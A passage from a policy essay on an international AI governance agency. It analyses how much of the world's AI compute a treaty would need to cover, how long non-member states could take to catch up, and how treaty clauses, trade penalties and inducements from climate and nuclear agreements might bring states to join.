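
However, nobody can copy a chip over the internet, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues defend the nuclear analogy by comparing AI chips to uranium. This is a good defence as long as frontier training needs thousands of chips. But better algorithms keep lowering that number, whereas a bomb still needs several kilograms of plutonium.

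Kratsios instead uses the comparison to warn that fear can stop a useful technology. But high construction costs and accidents such as Chernobyl held nuclear power back far more than international inspection did. South Korea gets roughly 30% of its electricity from reactors under IAEA safeguards and has also built reactors abroad.

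## How much of the world's computing power must be covered

If an agency works by counting chips, its founders need to know where the chips are and how many they can safely miss. By almost any measure they need the United States. Which other members they need depends on whether they count chips by host country, by owner or by the factory that made them. Coverage of 80% or 90% gives less protection than it appears to, because a hold-out could train a very capable model with less than 1% of the world's chips.

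### Where the chips are, who owns them and who makes them

Most AI compute is in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%. Epoch works mainly from customs records, which are informative because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then have to export them. The American share is still growing. It reached 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to Yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the data. (The UN panel's figures of 75% and 15% describe only the 500 largest AI supercomputers.)

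Data-centre buildings and electricity are more evenly spread than AI compute. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) put the capacity of data centres of every kind at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China. The rest of Asia and the Pacific has about 15, Europe, the Middle East and Africa together have 14, and Latin America has 2. China has about 22% of this capacity but only 10% of the world's AI compute, so it could house far more chips if it could get them.

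Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of their chips are in data centres outside the United States, and other firms own some of the 72% located in the country.

AI developers often use chips they don't own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and that Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. SpaceX owns the Colossus 1 data centre, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, May 2026) puts the world's total at about 20 million H100-equivalents and argues that most of it probably goes to purposes other than frontier AI, such as recommending videos and advertisements. An agency that covered only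 the frontier developers would leave out most of the hardware that a new competitor could train on.

Data centers can also serve users from a rival country. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips also helps Chinese models spread. The foreign compute that Chinese companies rent is equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2026 and may reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post story summarised in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). A count by location would assign those chips to countries such as Malaysia or Japan, and a count by owner might assign them to an American company.

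Counting by chip designer changes the list again. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of all AI compute, and that Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Google's share is growing quickly. Its partner Broadcom shipped Google chips with the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes a yearly AI index, found that one Taiwanese foundry, TSMC, makes the chips that provide almost all AI computing power.

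Which country an agency would need as a member to oversee Stargate UAE, a data centre that the Emirati company G42 is building in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to run, depends on what the agency wants to do. To send in inspectors, it would want the United Arab Emirates. To give orders to the operator, it would want the United States, whose courts and export officials have authority over OpenAI and Oracle. To stop the site from growing, it would want Taiwan. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found a similar split across the industry between where companies are based and where the work happens. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine of the AI supply chain positions they mapped, but only one of those activities takes place there. Companies based in Vietnam hold one position, while four activities take place in the country. Liu and Turobov warn that hosting either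 the headquarters or the site is not enough to give a government control.

### China's chips

China's computing power is harder to estimate than America's because some of its chips arrived illegally. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, which would then be about 2 million. The plausible range for smuggling is 290,000 to 1.6 million, which would put the total between about 1.6 million and 2.9 million.

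Customs officers can miss much of the trade in servers. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If these were all H100s, each drawing about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and other overheads, that would be about 1.1 million chips, well above Epoch's median. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat published figures for Chinese compute as lower bounds.

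Domestic production adds less than the number of chips suggests. Epoch AI compares Huawei's expected output with Nvidia's:

| Output in 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and would be about 6% even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals. Huawei's chips are weaker partly because their manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC fits 224 million.

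Memory is an even tighter limit for now. About 430,000 of Huawei's chips this year will use South Korean high-bandwidth memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch expects that stock to run out. Another 750,000 use slower memory and are better suited to running models than to training them. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much as China made in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has put off selling its chips abroad. China therefore has few chips to offer the other members of its World AI Cooperation Organization.

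Still, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, at least by the chips' rated speeds (Epoch AI). Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan, which says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. If this is true, Chinese developers can already train very large models without Nvidia.

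*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together they are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then worked out which chips Huawei was selling as each building opened.

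SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents of compute, about 14 times as much as Huawei's Horinger site. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, but the compute of the world's largest site has been doubling every seven months.

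American chip exports could narrow the gap faster than Chinese production can. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that exporting three million Nvidia H200s would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the sale would more than double China's present stock of compute. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s so far, but Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) describes American policy as undecided between making deals with China and enforcing the controls more strictly.

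### Coverage of four possible memberships

Epoch's headline figures do not divide the 18% of compute outside the United States and China among countries, so they give only a minimum and a maximum share for most groups. The minimum assumes that members other than the United States and China have no AI chips, and the maximum assumes that they have the whole 18%.

| Members | Compute in their territory | Compute their companies own | New AI chips made in their territory |
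|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 82% | At least 71% | Little |
| Pax Silica | 72–90% | At least 71% | Nearly all with Taiwan, little without |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 10–28% | At most 29% | A few percent |
| The 21 signatories of the September call | 0–18% | At most 29% | Almost none |

Pax Silica's true share is probably near the top of its range, since the group includes the EU, Japan, South Korea, India and the Emirates. The share of China's organisation is probably near the bottom of its range. The 21 signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and the Emirates, which all have some large data centres. But Japan, Britain, France and India are outside the group and must account for a good part of the 18%. Smuggled chips could add several percentage points to China's share and to the shares of the groups it belongs to.

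On paper, then, Pax Silica could cover slightly more compute than a pact between the United States and China. However, it would leave some 2 million H100-equivalents under one government, which could order its companies to pool a large part of them. A US–China pact would leave out more, about 3.6 million (18% of 20 million), but these would be scattered among all the other countries. American companies own some of these chips, and Washington could bind those companies wherever their data centres are. A US–China pact that covered members' companies abroad as well as members' territory would therefore cover more than 82% of the world's compute, although nobody has published figures that show how much more.

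Percentages also don't show how quickly the total is changing. The compute that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). Most of the chips that will exist in 2029 have not been made yet, which favours including Taiwan as a member if the agency can wait until then.

### What a hold-out could do

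The earlier formula for training compute, turned round, gives the time that a run takes:

time = total training compute ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

With 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation (the share of top speed achieved in practice), a run of 10^27 FLOP takes

10^27 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer that starts a year later needs only a third of the compute to reach the same capability. The table shows how long the run would take, depending on when it began.

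| Chips | Start now | In one year | In two years | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 289 days | 96 days | 32 days | 11 days |
| 10,000 | 2,894 days | 965 days | 322 days | 107 days |

A government with 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to finish if it started now. If it waited two years for better algorithms, it would finish in less than three. Small hold-outs therefore look harmless for some time and then catch up quickly, if someone keeps improving the algorithms and the hold-outs can learn about the improvements.

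Current figures for Horinger, a real site, can replace the assumed 100,000 chips. Its top speed is about 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision, and about half that at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40% utilisation, Horinger would take about 362 days to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, compared with about 26 days for Colossus 2. Because the number of chips at Horinger is uncertain, its time could be anywhere between 208 and 814 days. Utilisation may also be lower than 40%, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. At 25%, the central estimate would rise to 579 days.

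The size of the run matters even more, and 10^27 FLOP may be far too high, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26. Horinger could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which was near the frontier in 2025, took only about 4 × 10^24, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A thousand H100s could do that in about four months. These figures leave out the many experiments a developer runs before settling on a final design, but a hold-out that copied a known design could skip much of this work.

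The rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain input to the calculation. After three years, the owner of 10,000 chips would need 362 days to complete the large training run if algorithmic efficiency had doubled each year, 107 if it had tripled and 45 if it had quadrupled. Some improvements may also appear only in very large training runs, so a small hold-out might not benefit from all of them.

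The same formula gives the number of chips that an agency could safely leave outside its rules. Suppose the agency wants to stop any hold-out from completing a certain training run within a year, using today's algorithms. One H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year.

| Size of run to prevent | Most chips one hold-out may have | Share of the world's 20 million |
|---|---|---|
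| 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 | 0.4% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 | 0.04% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 79 | 0.0004% |

Many governments and companies could afford the 7,900 H100-equivalents in the middle row. A recent Nvidia chip such as the B300 is equivalent to about two and a half H100s and costs roughly $40,000, so the chips would cost about $126 million, not including the building and electricity. Huawei's production also looks more significant here than in the comparison with Nvidia. Its output for 2026 is eleven times the number in the top row, although many of those chips are poorly suited to training.

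The permitted share shrinks every year. If algorithms improve threefold in a year, a hold-out can be allowed only a third as many chips. The world's stock of AI compute has also been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so any given number of chips becomes a smaller share of the total. Together these changes reduce the permitted share roughly tenfold, from the 0.4% in the top row to 0.04% after a year.

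High coverage is more useful to an agency that only wants to keep its members ahead. If members with 80% of the compute all follow the same safety rules, they can slow down somewhat and still have better models than anyone outside. Their lead would keep a hold-out from overtaking them, but it would not protect them from an accident in the hold-out's laboratory. The suppliers' club needs this kind of coverage and the draft treaty needs the stricter kind, so their supporters can disagree about whether the same figures are reassuring.

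### What compute fails to measure

A count of large clusters misses a developer that trains one model across many small sites. The main obstacle to training this way is communication, because the chips have to share their corrections to the model's parameters. For the model with 400 billion parameters in the earlier examples, each exchange takes 640 seconds at 10 gigabits per second. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange data after every step, the run takes 65 times as long as it would without the delays. Exchanging data only every 500 steps makes the run about 13% longer, though the model may learn a little less from each step.

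The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s per unmonitored site would still be a serious obstacle. Together those chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes for each parameter. A site could therefore train a model of at most about 80 billion parameters unless it split the model across several sites, which would require much more communication. A limit of 1,000 chips per site would leave the developer far more freedom.

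**Copying from stronger models.** A developer can train a model on the answers of a better one, a method known as distillation. Suppose a hold-out downloads an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters and trains it further on a billion tokens of answers from a leading commercial model. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, this takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^9 = 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

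That is below the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft treaty would begin to monitor training. A distilled model usually remains weaker than the original, so distillation helps a hold-out catch up more than it helps it take the lead. Because of distillation, the compute a hold-out needs also depends on whom members sell access to and which models they publish.

Developers increasingly use compute after training, to let a model reason for longer or to run many copies of it at once. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10^11 for the same model. Chips spend much of this work waiting for memory, but even at 10% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could produce 1.25 million tokens per second, enough to run 25,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each. A hold-out that stole a capable model could therefore have a large artificial workforce without training anything, and a threshold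 for training runs would not apply to it.

Reinforcement learning makes training and running models even harder to tell apart. Much of its compute goes into the model's attempts at problems. Separate sites can run these with little communication, because they only need to send back finished attempts and receive updated versions of the model. The chips that Huawei designed mainly for running models could help with this stage.

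Arithmetic speed is an incomplete measure of how well chips run AI agents, which also depends heavily on memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. An agency that counted only H100-equivalents would have missed much of that growth.

### Data that would settle the dispute

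The most useful missing figure is probably how much the lists of hosts, owners and users overlap. Epoch AI's data on owners do not show where the chips are, and its data on individual data centres cover a minority of the world's stock. A register of every cluster above, say, 5,000 H100-equivalents, with its location, owner and main users, would show how much of the 18% is subject to American law and how much of the world's compute the 21 signatories host. The cloud companies already have most of this information.

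China's total needs better evidence too. Published estimates of its data-centre capacity, for AI and everything else, differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Knowing the number of working Chinese memory chips would be especially helpful, because memory determines how many AI processors Huawei can complete. If Epoch's forecast for 2028 is much too low, the suppliers' club has less time than its supporters think.

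Researchers could measure algorithmic progress more directly by giving a team the same 1,000 chips every year and recording how long it takes to train a model that passes a fixed set of tests. One team could use only published methods, while another, inside a leading company, could use everything the company knew. The difference between their training times would show how much a hold-out gains from published research.

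None of this would show how much compute it takes to build a dangerous model, which the two sides disagree about most. If it takes 10^28 FLOP, a hold-out needs about 790,000 H100s to finish within a year. Few places outside the United States and China could assemble that many soon, and a pact between the two might keep everyone else below that threshold for a few years. If it takes 10^25 FLOP, 790 chips are enough, and the agency would have to find clusters of that size in every country. Developers could narrow the range by testing models of several sizes for dangerous abilities and publishing each model's training compute, a figure many of them now keep secret.

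## Whether states outside can be induced to join

A government with less than 1% of the world's AI chips could break a limit on training, so an agency that imposes limits needs nearly every state able to acquire that many. It cannot force them to join, because no court or police force can make a sovereign state sign a treaty or stay in one. The economist Scott Barrett has studied how environmental treaties cope with this problem since *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), which examines what governments would agree to without outside enforcement. A treaty survives in these conditions only if each member does better by staying than by leaving.

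### Ten equal states

Suppose ten equally capable states can each restrain their AI development or carry on. Restraint costs a state 4 in lost income and advantage. It also makes the world safer, which is worth 1 to every state, including the one that restrains. If n states restrain,

a state that restrains gets n − 4, and a state that does not gets n

Each state gets 6 if all ten restrain and 0 if none does, so every state prefers universal restraint to a race. But a state that leaves the group saves 4 and loses only 1, which raises its score from 6 to 9. Leaving gains a state the same 3 points however many others restrain, so all ten leave and end up with 0.

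A minimum participation clause can prevent this. Suppose the treaty binds nobody until five states have ratified it, and lapses if membership falls below five. With exactly five members, each member gets 1 point and each outsider gets 5. A member that left would end the treaty and get 0, so it stays. An outsider that joined would get 2 instead of 5, so it stays out. Membership is therefore stable at five, and the ten states together get 30 points out of a possible 60.

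A clause requiring all ten states to join could secure the full gain of 60 points, because a single refusal would leave every state with 0. It would also let any state block the treaty. A state that expected to win the race might expect to lose 12 points by restraining itself, and it would refuse even if the other nine joined, because it would gain only 10 points in return. A state that wanted the treaty could also hold out for concessions, knowing that the other nine stood to gain 54 points between them.

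The threat behind such a clause is also not very believable. If one state refused to join, the other nine could rewrite the clause and go ahead. They would get 5 each instead of 0, while the state that refused would get 9. Barrett (1999) points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that governments do renegotiate treaties in this way. The threat is more believable if the clause is set at five, because if one of the five states left, the other four would gain nothing by carrying on.

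Barrett concludes from models of this kind that cooperation is often hardest to achieve when it would do the most good, because members then need heavy penalties to keep one another in, and heavy penalties usually hurt the states that impose them. Cooperation is easier between two states. If they deal with each other repeatedly and care enough about the future, each can respond to the other's cheating in kind, and their agreement can hold even though they are free to renegotiate it. With three or more states, full cooperation may be impossible. This is a reason to start with the United States and China, as long as the rest of the world stays well behind them.

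### Sums and weakest links

In the example, every state's restraint adds the same amount of safety, but some of an agency's work does not follow this pattern. Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) divides goods that countries share into three kinds. Cuts in greenhouse gases add up, wherever they happen. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest contributor, since one infected country is enough to keep the disease alive. Developing a new vaccine depends on the best single effort, because everyone can use the vaccine once it is invented.

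| An agency's task | What the result depends on | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the science, devising safety tests | The best single effort | Any group with enough expertise |
| Applying safety standards | The sum of members' efforts | As many developers as possible, above all the largest |
| Preventing anyone from building a dangerous system | The weakest contributor | Every state able to build one |
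| Inspecting to enforce such a limit | The weakest contributor | The same states |
| Developing AI jointly | The best single effort | A few states with chips and money |
| Distributing AI to poorer countries | The sum of contributions | Enough donors to pay for it |

Supporters of a small coalition and supporters of a global ban can both be right about membership, because which states must join depends on the aim. Britain could devise an excellent test for biological risks without China's help. But if the aim is to stop anyone anywhere from training a certain kind of model, Britain's restraint achieves little unless China also refrains.

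A task that depends on the weakest contributor can still succeed. The campaign against smallpox cost about $100 million in international aid and saved the world some $1.35 billion a year. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had a strong reason to do the same, because it could then stop vaccinating. The main obstacle was some poor countries' inability to eliminate it alone. Rich countries had strong reasons to help them, but paid so grudgingly that the campaign almost failed.

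Persuading every state to join is harder for AI than for smallpox eradication, because the last state outside an AI agreement may have the most to gain. A government gained nothing by being the last with smallpox, but the only government still developing superintelligence might expect to dominate the others. A ban on dangerous development therefore needs every capable state to take part, as eradication did, even though each has an incentive to leave, as it would with a treaty on emissions.

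### Penalties for staying out

Trade can change what a state gains by leaving. Suppose that each of the ten states trades chips and AI services with every other, that each of these relationships is worth 1 to both sides, and that members stop trading with outsiders. Now consider a state when m of the other nine have joined. Joining costs it 3 points, as before. It also loses its trade with the 9 − m outsiders but keeps its trade with the m members, so joining changes its score by

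−3 − (9 − m) + m = 2m − 12

If five others have joined, the result is −2 and the state stays out. If seven have joined, it is +2 and the state joins. Each new member then makes joining more attractive to the rest, until all ten belong and none wants to leave. The trade ban works only when membership is already large, so the treaty also needs a clause that delays its start until eight states have ratified. Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, finds a tipping point of this kind. He concludes that states generally struggle to enforce cooperation but find it fairly easy to coordinate, which means doing what the others do once they are confident the others will do it.

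In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) tested penalties using a model of the world economy with 15 regions. Members of a hypothetical club set a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders. He tried 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff.

| Carbon price per ton | Result |
|---|---|
| Any | With no tariff, no region joins |
| $25 | A tariff of 2–3% is enough for full membership |
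| $50 | A tariff of 5% brings over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | Even a 10% tariff fails to bring everyone in |

In one case Nordhaus modeled, the carbon price was $25 a ton and all the other rich countries had joined. Without a tariff, joining would have left the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4% tariff, joining would have left it $44.1 billion a year better off. Nordhaus also ran the model without a tariff, starting with a coalition of the industrial countries that had accepted targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. That coalition collapsed in every simulation.

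The failure at $100 is the most important result for AI. As the club demands more, the burden of joining rises steeply, while the penalty for staying out remains the same. A threat that persuades a government to make its developers test their models could be far too weak to persuade it to stop them from training. Belfield's proposed suppliers' club would require testing, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require a halt to training. That larger demand may be why the draft permits military strikes.

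Withholding chips also differs from charging a tariff. In Nordhaus's model, members make money from a small tariff, so they willingly impose it. A government that blocks chip exports costs its own companies sales. It might block them anyway if it feared leakage. Barrett thinks this fear is the main reason threats to restrict trade under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer were believable. But a government that does not regulate its own developers has no leakage to fear. Until the United States adopts binding rules at home, it has little reason to give up chip sales for the sake of safety rules abroad.

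Nordhaus assumes that outsiders will not retaliate, and wants governments to amend trade law to forbid retaliation. No amendment would stop China, which answered American trade measures in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many high-tech industries need. A large home market also helps an outsider withstand trade penalties. The commission that manages Atlantic tuna has restricted trade with countries that ignore its catch limits, but this has had limited effect because those countries can eat their own tuna or sell it to other non-members. The United States and China could similarly sell most of their AI at home.

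A club could require less of its outer members. Iverson (2024) extends the climate-club model with a second tier of countries, which must price carbon at a fixed fraction of the first tier's average or face tariffs. The first tier then sets a higher price, because each increase also raises the price required of the second. In the model, a first tier of just the United States and the EU is stable, and the world cuts emissions four and a half times as much as it would without coordination, though only a third as much as would be ideal. An AI agency might similarly have core members that accept strict inspections and outer members that only have to test their largest models. This design would suit standards better than a ban, since a country that was only partly restricted could still build the dangerous system.

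### How five treaties started

Almost all environmental treaties require a minimum number of ratifications before they take effect, but researchers know little about how well this works, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015). Five well-known treaties, two of them on nuclear weapons, used quite different clauses to determine when they would take effect.

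| Treaty | Ratifications needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and 40 others | In force in 1970; several nuclear powers outside |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 states with two-thirds of 1986 consumption | In force in 1989; now universal |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 44 named states | Still not in force |
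| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 states, including industrial countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | In force in 2005 without the United States |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 55 states with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | In force in 2016; the United States has left twice |

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only once most of the large consumers of ozone-damaging chemicals had joined. It banned members from trading the chemicals, or products containing them, with countries that stayed out. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, notes that members never had to carry out this threat. From 1990, rich members also paid poor ones for the extra cost of complying, and had contributed $2.27 billion by mid-2007. The treaty was also unusually attractive. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the United States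 would gain 65 times what it spent even if it acted alone, and the companies that made the old chemicals were in the best position to sell the substitutes.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until it is ratified by every state that took part in the talks and had a nuclear reactor. Negotiators set this condition so that no potential nuclear power could stay outside. India objected to being included and refused to sign. North Korea and Pakistan have not signed either, and China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. Any one of these nine states can keep the treaty from taking effect for the more than 170 that have ratified it. The preparatory organisation has nevertheless built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected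 North Korea's nuclear tests. An AI agency could likewise train inspectors and try out its methods while it waited for ratifications.

The United States produced about 36% of the emissions that counted towards the Kyoto Protocol's threshold, and Russia about 17%. When the United States pulled out in 2001, the other states still had 64%, enough for the treaty to continue. Without Russia they would have had only 47%, so Russia gained an unintended veto. Canada and Japan also used the American departure to get more generous rules on counting the carbon their forests absorbed, which weakened the treaty.

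Barrett argues that a treaty has to attract members, make them comply and change their behaviour substantially, all at once, and that achieving one of these usually makes the others harder. For example, a treaty can do little to punish members if it cannot stop them from leaving. Canada's emissions were about 30 percentage points above its Kyoto target by 2005, and in 2011 it announced that it was leaving.

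The United States and China joined the Paris Agreement together in September 2016, and it took effect two months later. It attracted members easily because each country chooses its own target. The first Trump administration faced no penalty when it began to withdraw in 2019, as Pomerleau (2020) observed in *Potential Challenges to a Climate Club*. Barrett thinks the agreement fails to assure countries that others will act, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

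The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by only three of the five nuclear powers to enter into force, so France and China could not block it, and they did not join until 1992. The drafters were probably right not to wait for them, or for India, Israel and Pakistan, because well over a hundred states have kept a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons that they might otherwise never have made. However, bringing a treaty into force without a state does nothing to restrain that state.

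### Three possible clauses for an AI agency

An AI agency could copy any of these approaches. On current figures, the United States hosts about 72% of the world's AI compute, China about 10% and all other countries 18%, so a share-based clause would work quite differently from the Kyoto Protocol's.

| Draft clause | Who could block it |
|---|---|
| **Named states.** The agreement takes effect when China, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States have ratified it. | Any of the five |
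| **Share of compute.** The agreement takes effect when states hosting 55% of the world's AI compute have ratified it. | Only the United States |
| **A mix, in two stages.** Rules on testing and incident reports take effect when 20 states have ratified. Limits on training take effect when China and the United States have also ratified and members host 90% of AI compute. | Testing: no single state. Limits: China, the United States, or other states that together host more than 10% |

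The list of named states would include both leading powers and several essential suppliers of chips, memory and chipmaking machines. It would also repeat the mistake of the test ban treaty, because a change of government in any of the five states could block the whole agreement. South Korea or the Netherlands could demand major concessions in return for signing, or a great power could demand them on its behalf.

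The United States alone could meet a threshold set as a share of the world's compute, so this condition is less neutral than it looks. If the threshold were above 28%, other countries could not meet it without the United States, because together they host only 28%. To make China's membership necessary as well, the threshold would have to be above 90%, but then any group of countries with a tenth of the world's compute could also block the agreement. The drafters would have to measure the shares in a fixed year, as the drafters of the Montreal Protocol did, or the shares would change as countries built data centres.

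The mix seems the best of the three because it fits the clause to the task. Twenty states can do useful work on testing, but limits would be pointless without two particular countries, so they take effect only once both have joined. Barrett similarly recommends replacing a single comprehensive climate treaty with separate, linked agreements, each with its own means of enforcement. The danger is that governments treat the first stage as sufficient and never reach the second.

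The clause also needs to say what happens when a member leaves. In the ten-state example, members stay because the treaty lapses if one of them leaves. Most real clauses govern only when a treaty takes effect, and the Paris Agreement continued without the United States. The limits on training could end automatically if China or the United States withdrew. Each would then know that leaving would free its rival from the limits too, although each would also keep a veto over them for as long as the agreement lasted.

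### What members could offer or withhold

A trade ban or a subsidy can induce a state to join an AI agency only if the state needs the trade or the money. Most of the states that depend most on the agency's members for these could not break its limits.

**Access to AI chips** is the strongest inducement for countries that want large data centres but cannot make the hardware, and the Secure Chips Agreement relies on it. It has less effect on China, which ordered few of the H200 chips available to it, and none on the United States, whose companies design most AI chips.

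Suppliers could also avoid bargaining with each buyer by changing the product. In the 1970s, governments that had failed to limit the oil that tankers dumped at sea agreed instead to require separate tanks for oil and ballast water. Inspectors could easily see whether a ship had them, and ports could turn away ships that did not. As more ports did so, owners had to comply if they wanted to trade widely. By late 2003, the treaty's 127 parties accounted for almost 97% of the world's shipping tonnage, and International Task Force on Global Public Goods describes compliance as perfect. If every advanced chip from Nvidia, AMD and Google came with a location check, any government that bought those chips would get the check too, whether or not it had signed an agreement, but Huawei's customers would not.

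**Access to models** is easier to withdraw than chips, because a developer can cut off a country's users within hours, as Europe learned in June 2026. But the loss affects hospitals and businesses before it affects the government, and they can switch to open-weight models that are some months behind. Each withdrawal also gives other countries a reason to avoid depending on the supplier, so an agency could probably use this threat only a few times.

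**Shared benefits** could include money, computing time, training and early use of new medicines. In the ten-state example, a sixth state loses 3 points by joining, while the five existing members together gain 5, so they could pay it slightly more than 3 and still benefit. But with six members and a clause set at five, one member's departure would no longer end the treaty, so each of the original five would be tempted to leave. Barrett finds that payments alone hardly increase the cooperation that states can sustain. Nordhaus adds that if members can divide the gains however they like, some can always do better by forming a new majority and cutting the others' share.

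Payments help when combined with penalties. Under the Montreal Protocol, they made it fair to threaten penalties against poor countries that had done little to damage the ozone layer. For an AI agency, paying for regulators and testing laboratories in Kenya or Indonesia would be cheap and would meet the demand for capacity-building that governments made at the UN. But it would not compensate a great power for giving up a lead in AI that it hoped would make it dominant this century.

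Security guarantees have persuaded some states to give up nuclear weapons. In the 1970s, the United States got South Korea to abandon a weapons programme by threatening the alliance that protected it and American help with nuclear power. Ukraine gave up the weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1994, in return for assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. A government asked to give up advanced AI for a promise of protection will remember this. The offer could still appeal to American allies such as Japan, but not to China or the United States, because they would be the ones giving the guarantees and no third country could protect either from the other.

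**Sanctions** on ordinary trade could influence the United States, which has yielded to a trade threat before. In 2002, it imposed tariffs on steel that the World Trade Organization (WTO) found illegal. The EU prepared tariffs on products such as citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the next presidential election, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin. But the United States wanted to remain in the WTO, and the dispute concerned one industry. It would resist much harder if the Europeans threatened tariffs on orange juice to stop American companies from training their best models. Barrett also warns that countries would see harsh sanctions as illegitimate if the sanctions enforced an unfair agreement, and might start a trade war.

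The best inducement for China and the United States to join is probably each other's restraint. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* describes how climate talks stalled in the 2000s because the United States would not accept targets unless China and India did, while China and India wanted rich countries to go first. A clause that binds neither power until both have ratified means that neither has to go first, but it cannot help if one of them would rather race to develop advanced AI.

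### Evidence that would settle the question

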